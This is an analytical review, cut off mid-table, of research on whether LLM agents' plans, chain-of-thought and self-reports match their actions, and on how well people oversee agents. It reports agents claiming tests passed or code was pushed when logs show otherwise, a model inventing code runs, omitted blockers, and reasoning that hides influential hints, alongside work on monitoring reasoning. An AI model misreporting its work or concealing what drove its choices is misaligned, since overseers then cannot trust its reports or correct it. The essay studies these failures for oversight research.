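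Some plans are impossible in ways that are hard to see when reading them. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) presents 50 tasks written in ordinary English, each with a hidden set of formal rules. The rules determine whether each action is possible when the agent takes it and whether the goal is reachable at all. In one of the five settings, trucks and an aeroplane have to deliver packages, and a truck can't unload a package it isn't carrying.

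The best configuration, GPT-4o prompted to reason first, wrote a complete and valid plan for 78% of the solvable tasks. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the four models' plans included at least one impossible action. A reader would have to track every truck and package to find such an action.

The same models did worse when they acted step by step instead of writing the whole plan first. The best step-by-step agent solved 40% of the tasks. The setting didn't make the task harder, because the agents could have looked up the rules, written a full plan and then carried it out. They checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, and an impossible action ended about two-thirds of the runs on solvable tasks.

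Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution. In one, the researchers had removed the only truck in the destination city. The models recognised that these tasks were impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts, so a confident plan was no evidence that a task could be done. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested only versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which are older models not trained for long reasoning, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents. Checking plans against formal rules is more applicable to current agents than those rates are, because the rules can catch an impossible step however convincing the plan sounds.

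Plans may also divide a task differently than a person would. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) compared plans by GPT-5 nano, a small model, with human plans for 104 tasks on live websites. The human plans averaged 3.0 steps and the model's 5.5. About 61% of the human steps had a direct counterpart in the model's plan, and another 30% appeared as several smaller steps. Only 4% were missing. But 29% of the model's steps matched nothing in the human plan.

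An extra step can be sensible, such as searching elsewhere for a video-game guide if the first search fails. A step that looks right but is wrong can be a worse problem. One human plan called for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015, while the matching step in the model's plan filtered for cars made before 2015. Somebody skimming the model's plan could easily miss that it dropped the lower limit and excluded 2015.

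The comparison is weakened by its use of a language model to do the matching. GPT-5 nano also drafted the "human" plans from points that experts had marked as essential, although the researchers then corrected them by hand. Plans in a formal planning language were shorter, at 4.4 steps, and only 15% of their steps were unmatched. Aghzal and colleagues still found that most problems arose later, when the agent had to turn a reasonable subgoal into the right clicks.

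*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's actions follow the reasoning it writes immediately before them, rather than a plan written at the start. Gemma 2 27B played a game in which pressing a button gives a random reward and some buttons give higher rewards on average. It was told to use a standard method that scores each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus that is larger for buttons it has tried less often. If red has the highest average but the player has never pressed yellow, the method picks yellow, because yellow might be better still.

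The model had to write out the method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations pointed to the correct button 87% of the time. In 58% of those cases (64% according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, and in only 21% did it press the button its calculations pointed to. The researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. Someone who checked the model's arithmetic in those cases would have found it correct, but would have predicted the wrong button most of the time.

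The 58% shouldn't be applied to current agents, because Gemma 2 is small and old by current standards, and Schmied and colleagues report that further training with rewards narrows the gap. But the result does show that a model can reason correctly and then take an action that doesn't match its reasoning, even when the two are only a line apart. Testing whether a model's written reasoning causes its actions at all requires separate experiments that change the reasoning.

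### Plans, logs and reports from real coding work

Benchmark tasks are short and artificial. The largest comparison on ordinary work is *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), which covers 5,851 sessions of real developers working with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The agents made 355,942 tool calls.

To compare prose with tool calls, the researchers sorted everything into six types of action: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, managing task lists or other agents, and everything else. Each session then yields up to three sequences: the plan P, the log L and the report R. Divergence measures how much of the plan is missing from the log or out of order:

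Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|.

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both the plan and the log, even with other steps in between. |P| is the number of steps in the plan. Divergence is 0 if the log contains the whole plan in order and 1 if it contains none of its steps.

Suppose an agent writes, "I'll read the config, update the handler and run the tests." It reads two files, runs the tests, edits the handler and reads the handler again. It then reports, "I updated the handler and ran the tests." If we label each action by type, the plan is read, write, execute; the log is read, read, execute, write, read; and the report is write, execute.

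| Measure | What it compares | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Share of the plan that the log doesn't contain in order | 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 |
| Omission | Share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to | 1 − 2/5 = 0.60 |
| Repair | Share of the report found in order in the plan, minus the share found in order in the log | 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.50 |

Both claims in this invented report are true, but they appear in the order of the plan. The agent ran the tests before the edit, so nobody has tested the fix. The developer will assume that the agent ran the tests on the new code.

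Divergence in the real sessions averaged 0.36, close to the value in the example. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their stated steps. These figures cover the 2,646 sessions that had both a log and a plan the researchers could extract, fewer than half of all sessions.

The measure can overstate how closely an agent followed its plan, because any edit counts as a match for a planned edit, even if the agent changed a different file. It can also understate this, because the researchers combined the agent's formal task lists with the plans it wrote in prose along the way. In sessions that had both, the two overlapped very little, so an agent could follow one closely and still diverge from the combined plan.

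On average, the self-reports omitted 90.6% of the agent's actions, but this figure mainly reflects how short the reports were. The typical session had 59 actions, while the typical report made four claims. Since each claim could match only one action, such a report could cover at most 7% of the actions, even if the agent was honest and careful. Some omissions may also be reasonable, since "I updated the handler" may be a good summary of ten separate edits.

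The researchers also gave a language model each report alone and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log. Its reconstructions scored an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Short reports score low on this measure too, because four correct actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59. A developer can't rebuild a session from its report, but few would expect to. It matters much more whether the report omits an action the developer needed to know about, and neither measure captures that.

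The repair index measures how much more a report resembles the agent's plan than the log of what happened. The median across all sessions was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan. But the index rose as the agent strayed further from its plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. In the sessions with the most divergence, reports resembled the abandoned plan more than the log.

Part of this pattern follows from the formulas. If the log contains the whole plan in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the repair index can't be above zero. More generally, the index can't exceed the divergence multiplied by |P|/|R|. In the example, that limit is 0.33 × 3/2 = 0.50, which is the report's repair index. Low divergence rules out a high repair index, so the formulas alone would make divergence and the repair index rise together to some extent.

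Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report, and the relationship hardly changed, but this doesn't remove the limit that divergence places on the index. High divergence allows a high index but doesn't guarantee one, so the reports from the most divergent sessions are still evidence of a lean towards the plan, although the correlation probably overstates it. Comparing each report with the plans from other, similar sessions would show how much resemblance arises by chance.

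The data also can't show why reports lean this way. Unless the software has removed the plan, the model can still read it when writing the report, and may simply summarise it. The model may also have learned in training to write tidy accounts. Neither explanation requires an intention to deceive.

### Steps that never happened

A false report is more dangerous than a short one. To count false claims, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't settle. The measure failed when they checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, because the model and the human coder agreed on only 56% of them (kappa 0.19). The model labelled 67% of the claims as supported, and the human labelled 36% as supported. Of the 63 claims that the human rejected, the model had labelled 37 as supported.

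The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall figure of 35% unsupported claims. They suspect the true share is higher, since the model's errors mostly favoured the agent. They can't estimate the true share from the hand-checked sample either, because they chose it to include every kind of verdict rather than to represent all reports. The same failure could affect others who use one language model to check another's reports, since the checker may accept a claim because it sounds like something the agent would have done.

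In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass." Its log contained twelve actions, but the only commands it had run were text searches through the test files, so it had never started the tests. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained only file reads, three edits and commands for viewing the changes. A third reported creating a pull request, a formal proposal to merge code, when it had only inspected an earlier automated check.

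A missing action doesn't prove a claim is false. The tests might well have passed if the agent had run them, and a developer could have pushed the changes by hand. But a developer who reads "All tests pass" will believe someone has seen them pass. About a third of all claims in the reports were about outcomes such as passing tests, and these are often the claims a developer most wants to rely on.

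In 2025, the research lab Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model and published the results in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The model often claimed to have run code in conversations where it had no tool for running code. When users questioned this, it defended the claim with further inventions, such as having used a laptop outside the chat. Anyone with the log could spot the false claim without careful matching, because the log would be empty, but a user who sees only the conversation can't make that check.

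Newer models still leave out things that a user needs to know. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) compares the two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI treats this as a form of deception, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers it under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

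This kind of omission would barely change the average in the coding sessions, because a failed attempt to open a file is one action among dozens. But that failure may matter more to the user than anything else in the run. If the agent couldn't open the sales figures and wrote the summary anyway, the summary would be worthless even if every other sentence in the agent's report were accurate.

Developers are also trying to fix the problem through training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. These are the right steps to target because a flattering summary is likely to omit them. But a confession is still a self-report, so someone has to compare it with the log to see how complete it is.

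### Is it a fault to leave the plan?

Sometimes leaving the plan is the only sensible thing to do. In another ALFWorld example from Oota and colleagues, an agent had to heat a tomato and throw it away. Its plan allowed for a tomato in the fridge or on the countertop, so it was still following the plan when it opened the fridge and then took a tomato from the countertop. If the plan had mentioned only the fridge, taking the tomato from the countertop would have been the right way to depart from it. The agent later departed from its actual plan, and this time it was a failure. After heating the tomato, it kept opening, closing and examining the microwave until the published log ends, without ever going to the bin.

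The success rates confirm that keeping to a plan is different from completing the task. In the ordinary loop, Qwen3.6 kept its plan in 24% of ALFWorld runs but solved 54% of the tasks, so it must have succeeded while breaking its plan in at least roughly 30% of runs. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept its plan in 45% of runs but completed only 4% of the tasks, so it failed in most of the runs where it kept its plan. The web agents that Aghzal and colleagues tested also solved more tasks when they could replan once after a failure, even though GPT-5 nano's new plain-language plans were less like the human ones.

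In the real coding sessions, too, developers were just as likely to change or remove the agent's code later whether or not the agent had followed its plan. The odds ratio was 1.00, where 1 means no relationship, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.35. Later edits are a rough sign of error, since developers also rewrite good code and overlook bad code. Still, if straying from the plan were usually a mistake, developers should have changed or removed the code at least somewhat more often when the agent strayed.

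Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this to Suchman's view that plans are resources for action and don't determine its course. The coding agents' behaviour fits that view, and their reports fit Suchman's point that people make an action look planned after the event. But the results don't refute Vera and Simon, who meant plans that include what to do when things go wrong. A typical plan in these sessions was a list of about six steps, with little room for contingencies.

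For oversight, however, it isn't enough that the agent usually had a good reason to change course. Suppose an overseer approves a plan to copy a database table, check the copy and delete the original. One agent copies the table and deletes the original without checking the copy. Another copies the table, checks the copy, finds it damaged and leaves the original alone. Both carried out two of the three planned steps in order, so both have a divergence of 0.33, even though the first may have destroyed the only good data and the second was right to keep the original.

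In both cases, the overseer believes something false about what happened until somebody corrects it. The approval was for a sequence in which the check protected the data, so it doesn't cover the sequence without the check. If the first agent then reports that it "copied the table, checked the copy and deleted the original", its report will match the plan, and the overseer could discover the missing check only from the log.

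## Do the steps a model writes down cause what it does next?

An action log can show that an agent carried out every step it announced, but not why it chose as it did. Suppose a user asks an agent to choose between two suppliers and mentions that the manager likes supplier A. The agent writes that it will compare prices, compare delivery times and then choose. It does all three in that order and picks supplier A, saying that A delivers faster. Without the remark about the manager, it would have picked B and praised B's prices. The log matches the plan, but the agent never stated what decided the choice. An overseer who believes the stated reason will expect the agent to pick the faster supplier next time too.

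A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before an answer or action, and reasoning models are trained to write a long one. Like a stated plan, these steps become part of the text the model works from, so they can affect what it does next. But that text also includes the user's message, so the model can work directly from the message and bypass the steps. Many researchers still treat the steps as an explanation of the model's behaviour. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way to make models interpretable, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

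### Four ways to test a written step

Researchers test the steps by changing something and seeing what else changes. The table applies the four main tests to the supplier example.

| Test | What researchers do | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a step | Remove the sentence about delivery times and let the model continue | Whether later text depends on that sentence | A fact the model used but could also find elsewhere in the text |
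| Corrupt a step | Change A's delivery time from 2 days to 20 and let the model continue | Whether the mistake carries through to the choice | Why nothing changed: the model may have ignored the step or quietly corrected it |
| Cut the text short | Stop after the price comparison and ask for a choice | Whether the model needs the later steps | Whether the steps it does need describe its real reasons |
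| Add a hint | Insert the manager's remark, keep the cases where the choice changes, and look for a mention of it | Whether the model leaves out a cause that the researchers know about | Every cause that the researchers didn't plant |

Deleting, corrupting or cutting short the steps tests whether the text affects what follows, while adding a hint tests whether the text mentions something that affected the answer. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. For example, if the written step were changed to give A's delivery time as 20 days, the agent might well switch to B, which would show that the step matters. But the agent would still not have mentioned the manager.

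### Answering the parts separately

Two studies from 2023 established these tests. Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as a suggested answer, or worked examples in which the right choice was always A. The features changed models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or added mistakes to it, and found that the answers often stayed the same. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, they tested models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, and the one with 13 billion depended on its reasoning most. The largest models may have depended on it less because they could answer many of the questions without it, so low dependence doesn't have to mean that the reasoning was dishonest.

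Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, then tested whether a breakdown could make the reasoning more faithful. This is still the most direct test of that idea. They used an early Claude model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, and their main method, factored decomposition, works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and writes a list of simpler sub-questions. To find out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, it asks when each band formed.
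2. The model answers each sub-question in a separate context, where it can't see the original question or the other sub-questions.
3. It receives the answers, updates the list and repeats the process until it has enough information.
4. It reads the original question again, together with the sub-questions and their answers, and chooses.

For comparison, the model also wrote ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and in a third method it asked and answered sub-questions in one continuous text.

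| Measure | Ordinary reasoning | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in one step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the text short (higher means more reliance on the steps) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

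The middle column is the most relevant to showing people an agent's behaviour in parts. Writing the reasoning as sub-questions tripled the share of answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning, so the answer depended much more on the steps. But it hardly changed how much cutting the text short affected the answer, and it made the model more likely to follow the user's wrong suggestion, which the reasoning still never mentioned. Answering the sub-questions separately worked much better against the suggestion, because the model couldn't see it while answering them. The remaining loss of 9.2 points presumably arose when the model wrote the list of sub-questions or made the final choice, since it could see the suggestion at both stages.

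Answering sub-questions separately lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with ordinary reasoning. This method was still 2.1 points more accurate on average than giving the model worked examples and having it answer without reasoning, but 2.3 points less accurate on elementary science questions. Some sub-questions made no sense without the original question, and sometimes the answers supported several choices.

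The researchers tested only one model, and they first chose their worked examples to suit the separate method. Nobody seems to have repeated the faithfulness tests on a current reasoning model. *Researchy Questions* (2024) used the same method for open-ended questions, where it scored highest, but the scores measured the quality of the answers rather than the faithfulness of the reasoning. In the study by Oota and colleagues, agents that handed subgoals to separate workers also solved more tasks, but that study didn't measure faithfulness either.

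### What reasoning models leave out

Reasoning models write far more than the models of 2023 did, but they still often leave out what influenced their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested for this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For a group of hints that included an answer obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

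Anthropic also trained models on tasks that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose it more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that influenced them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using the same six kinds of hint. The share of influential hints that a model acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are also usually much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.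 Either way, an interface that shows only the final answer would hide most of these acknowledgements. Even someone who reads everything will miss some influences. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found no acknowledgement anywhere in 11.8% of 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint.

These percentages depend heavily on how one judges whether a text acknowledges the hint. Young reports that three automatic methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For hints presented as someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance (kappa 0.06). So the higher rates for some newer models are not firm evidence that models have become more likely to acknowledge hints since Anthropic's study.

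*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself. It argues that leaving out a hint doesn't make reasoning unfaithful, because we shouldn't assume that a step-by-step account can include everything a model computes. This is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't much help the overseer of the supplier agent, who most needed to know about the manager's remark.

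METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, responds in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by pointing out that Anthropic's hints were very easy to use. A model can copy the professor's answer without writing anything down. But if a harmful plan is too complicated to work out without writing, some of it should appear in the text.

To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and paired them with maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. If a model then got the right answer, it must have used the clue. METR counted the reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. If the clue were "7 + 8 × 2", a model that claimed to have seen the multiplication in a dream but then did the sum would pass. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing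 out their reasoning, METR found only three possible failures. When METR counted only reasoning that mentioned the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even with difficult clues, because they often showed the steps without saying where they came from.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 judge whether the first model had really solved the problem. It saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. The detection rate stayed at about 99% even for the easiest clues. If 10 runs in 1,000 used a clue, such a detector would catch nearly all of them and wrongly flag about 38 others. A person could probably check all the flagged runs.

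This is good news about some kinds of bad behaviour, but the experiment had two advantages over ordinary oversight. METR had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more often. The other advantage is that on a very hard maths problem, an answer without a proper derivation looks suspicious. An agent choosing between two decent suppliers can write a sound argument for either one, so its reasoning need not have a suspicious gap.

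*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how this could happen. A model makes many small choices as it writes, and hidden information can nudge each one slightly while the text stays plausible. The supplier agent might spend two sentences on A's fast delivery and only half a sentence on B's price. Every sentence could be true, and each could affect the final choice, so tests that edit the steps would find nothing wrong. The article also argues that such nudges could produce some harmful behaviour but not complicated scheming. Dhoot found a similar divide across 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but rarely did this with hints that required calculation.

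### When the steps do affect the action

Newer tests that edit the steps also suggest that the steps affect the answer more on harder tasks. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that the small model Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, put a mistake in one step, removed everything after it and had the model continue. The mistake led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The last figure may be too high, because two people who checked a sample judged that the model had ignored the mistake in many of the cases counted. On the school maths problems, the model nearly always reached the right answer without commenting on the mistake. A wrong step in an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the answer is wrong, and even a correct step reveals little about how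 the model reached its answer.

Jia and Mu see a problem for monitoring on both easy and hard tasks. On hard tasks, they argue, a mistake in the written steps spreads before a monitor can act. That depends on whether the agent waits for approval before each action. If it does, an overseer can catch the mistake in time, and doing so is useful because the mistake would otherwise affect what the agent does next.

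Editing the words may also exaggerate how much a model relies on a step. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared editing with activation patching, which changes the numbers inside the model but not the visible words. They gave Qwen3-4B puzzles that required looking up one invented fact after another. When they edited a step's words, the model gave the answer implied by the change 88.2% of the time. When they instead replaced the model's internal numbers for that step with those from a run where the step was different, it did so 76.9% of the time. The gap was 20 points on two-step puzzles and 7 on six-step ones. Part of the gap may come from the patching method, since patching the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time.

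The clearest evidence for agents comes from *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026). In it, an agent has to archive unlocked log files without moving locked ones. The agent sometimes gets a message that a file's lock has changed, without the new state, so it has to work out from the history whether the file is locked. Without reasoning, 22.8% of the moves and deletions that Qwen3-8B attempted were on locked files, compared with about 2% with reasoning. In a separate test on saved histories, meaningless filler of the same length did not reproduce the benefit.

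The researchers then swapped the reasoning between pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. When the file was locked, the agent moved it in 43 of 114 cases if given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, and never if given the reasoning it had written for the locked one. When they kept the reasoning the same and changed the history, the action changed in at most two cases. The written steps therefore affected what this agent did. A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, behaved similarly in this test, but swapping its reasoning made little difference when the file's lock had changed since the start.

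When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the sentences in the agent's reasoning about whether the file was locked, the agent's decision to move the file changed in just one case. The agent seems to have followed the reasoning's conclusion about what to do. An overseer who corrects a false fact but leaves the conclusion alone may see the agent do the same thing.

Older notes can also mislead an agent. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a later event locked it. The agent still moved the file in 31 of them when it acted without reasoning again, and in 21 when it reasoned first. A plan written at the start of a long task could likewise affect later actions after the facts behind it have changed.

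The text can also lag behind the decision. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze with a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. In the 753 decisions where the text explicitly stated a choice of move, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, typically more than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. Much of the text before "I'll go left" may therefore support a move that the model would already have chosen if interrupted.

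That later text could still change the action. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it favoured the move from that decision over its original move by roughly four to one. Even when the model put at least 95% probability on one move, adding a sentence that called the second-best move correct changed its choice in 62.5% of cases. So an overseer who intervenes late in the reasoning may still be able to change the action, even if the model's preference settled early.

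### People misjudge which step mattered

Even if the steps affect one another, a reader still has to work out how. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can. They collected 30 reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 school maths problems, and divided them into sentences. For each sentence they studied, they removed one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest and had the model rewrite the studied sentence. They turned off random sampling so that only the removal could change the result. They counted the removed sentence as a cause if the new sentence had a clearly different meaning. Another language model compared the meanings, and the researchers checked 200 of its judgements and agreed with all of them.

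Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw a highlighted target sentence and four highlighted earlier ones, and had to pick the only one of the four that would change the target if it were missing. They also saw the beginning of the sentence that the model wrote instead, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%. A background in science, experience with AI and extra time made no significant difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only 40% of those questions (42% according to the abstract). Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% for Qwen's, which is worse than guessing.

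In one question, a man runs several 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence gives the length of each sprint. The earlier sentence that influences it is the one where the model proposes to go through the problem step by step. Without that sentence, the model starts writing about what it should find first. A sensible reader could instead choose an earlier sentence that repeats the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres. But the model can still read the length in the problem itself, and removing the repeated facts doesn't change the target.

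The test uses a narrow meaning of "cause". The model may have used the repeated fact even though it could manage without it. It may also reach the same answer after a sentence is changed, especially in maths problems this easy. The low scores are strong evidence that people can't tell, just from reading, which sentences affect the next one. They don't prove that people can't find a mistake in a reasoning text, which is a different skill.

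Coherent text makes it hard to tell which written steps caused later ones, because readers connect sentences by meaning. If one sentence supplies a number and a later one uses it, the first seems to have led to the second, as it usually would in a person's argument. Readers skip phrases such as "let me break this down" as padding, but these can determine what kind of sentence the model writes next. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the written steps can be an important part of how a model reaches its answer, and can read as a logical argument for it, without faithfully explaining the computation. When the steps read as a good argument, readers have less reason to look for another cause, such as a remark about which supplier the manager likes.

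## How well do people oversee agents through plans and lists of steps?

Most oversight is easier than working out which written step led to which. A person supervising an agent usually has to decide whether a plan is good enough to start, whether to allow the next action, or whether a finished result is right. Recent experiments have tested how well people make these decisions when they can see an agent's plan or a list of its steps.

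### Editing the plan and approving each action

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 248 people recruited online used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model by then. For each of six simulated everyday tasks, the assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned every main step into one action, such as creating an alarm.

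One group could edit the plan before the assistant started by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Another could check each action and then approve it, give feedback or choose a different one. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Each group had 60 to 64 people. The table shows how often the tasks ended with the right result.

| Task | What was wrong at the start | No involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
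|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Faulty plan | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Faulty plan | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Faulty plan | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | Nothing | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Nothing | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound plan, but the assistant often chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
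| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Neither editing nor checking actions significantly improved average results across the tasks. Editing significantly improved results on the currency exchange task but significantly worsened them on the alarm task, while checking actions significantly improved results only on the trip task.

In the currency task, the plan put both exchanges into one main step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of the exchanges every time. A tutorial had explained this rule, and the people who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step, but only about one in eight of them ended up with both exchanges.

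The alarm plan was already correct, and some people's edits made it worse. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and they deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them.

Reviewing the trip plan couldn't have revealed the fault, because it arose later, when the assistant picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who checked each action could correct the choice, but more than three-quarters still ended up with the wrong result. Across all six tasks, 235 of the 717 runs with a top-rated plan failed, mostly on the trip. Nearly all of these failures happened because the assistant filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

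Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to give the right result. He and colleagues counted this trust as calibrated if the person trusted a plan with the top rating or distrusted any other plan. All four groups scored about 50%. The results for single tasks show that people trusted almost every plan rather than guessing. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 81% to 97% trusted each sound plan, and 79% to 97% trusted each faulty one. Half of the original plans were sound, so trusting every one would score exactly 50%.

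This measure is slightly unfair to the participants. The credit card plan counted as faulty, but it led to the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is a better test because it never worked unless somebody edited it, and 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look right. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement.

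Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. People were less confident in the plan when they could edit it, and less confident in the execution when they could check it. Neither kind of involvement made their trust better calibrated, so the lower confidence did not help them single out the faulty cases.

The study can't show whether people would have trusted the assistant less without a step-by-step plan, because everyone saw one. It also can't separate the effects of risk from those of plan quality, because the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier were also the three with faulty plans. The success rates come from a far weaker model than those people use now. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, but there is little reason to think the mistakes left in their plans are easier to see.

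People can also ask for a revised plan. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Some plans came from a conventional planning program that was always right. Others came from GPT-4o and were right half the time. In one version, participants chose a line of the plan and the model rewrote everything from that line on.

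After the rewrite, trust in the planner rose from 4.12 to 4.45 on a seven-point scale. Trust in the version that couldn't revise its plans fell from 3.97 to 3.85 once people learned whether the plan was right. But participants correctly judged an average of 1.38 out of 2 revised plans, compared with 1.52 out of 2 ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues warn that a model could gain trust this way without planning any better. The worry is sensible, but the study doesn't establish it, because neither the rise in trust nor the drop in accuracy was statistically significant.

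In the same study, explanations significantly improved people's judgement of plans, to 1.76 out of 2. But each explanation included whether the plan was correct, and people read it before giving their verdict. The result shows that people do better when they have the answer, though they still went wrong about 12% of the time.

### Checking a finished run

Agents that browse the web can be slow, so people often want to leave them running and check the result later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this kind of checking, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, shows its plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

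In the first experiment, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. They got a wrong result in 1 of 9 completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare the cost of annual passes and day tickets at an aquarium. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none reached the right answer.

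The one failure with the pizza happened because the participant believed the agent's text, which listed three items as added to the cart when the cart held only two. More often, people found the text too long and repetitive to read properly. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

For the second experiment, the researchers designed three shorter summaries, all linked to annotated screenshots:

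- A flowchart showed the main actions as boxes, with arrows for their order.
- A cited summary justified the answer in a short text with a brief overview of the process, and people could click on underlined phrases to see the evidence.
- A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with ticks beside those completed. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying museum membership wouldn't bring guests.

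Participants judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct. They saw three answers with each design, two wrong and one right, and could also open the full record of each run.

| Design | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
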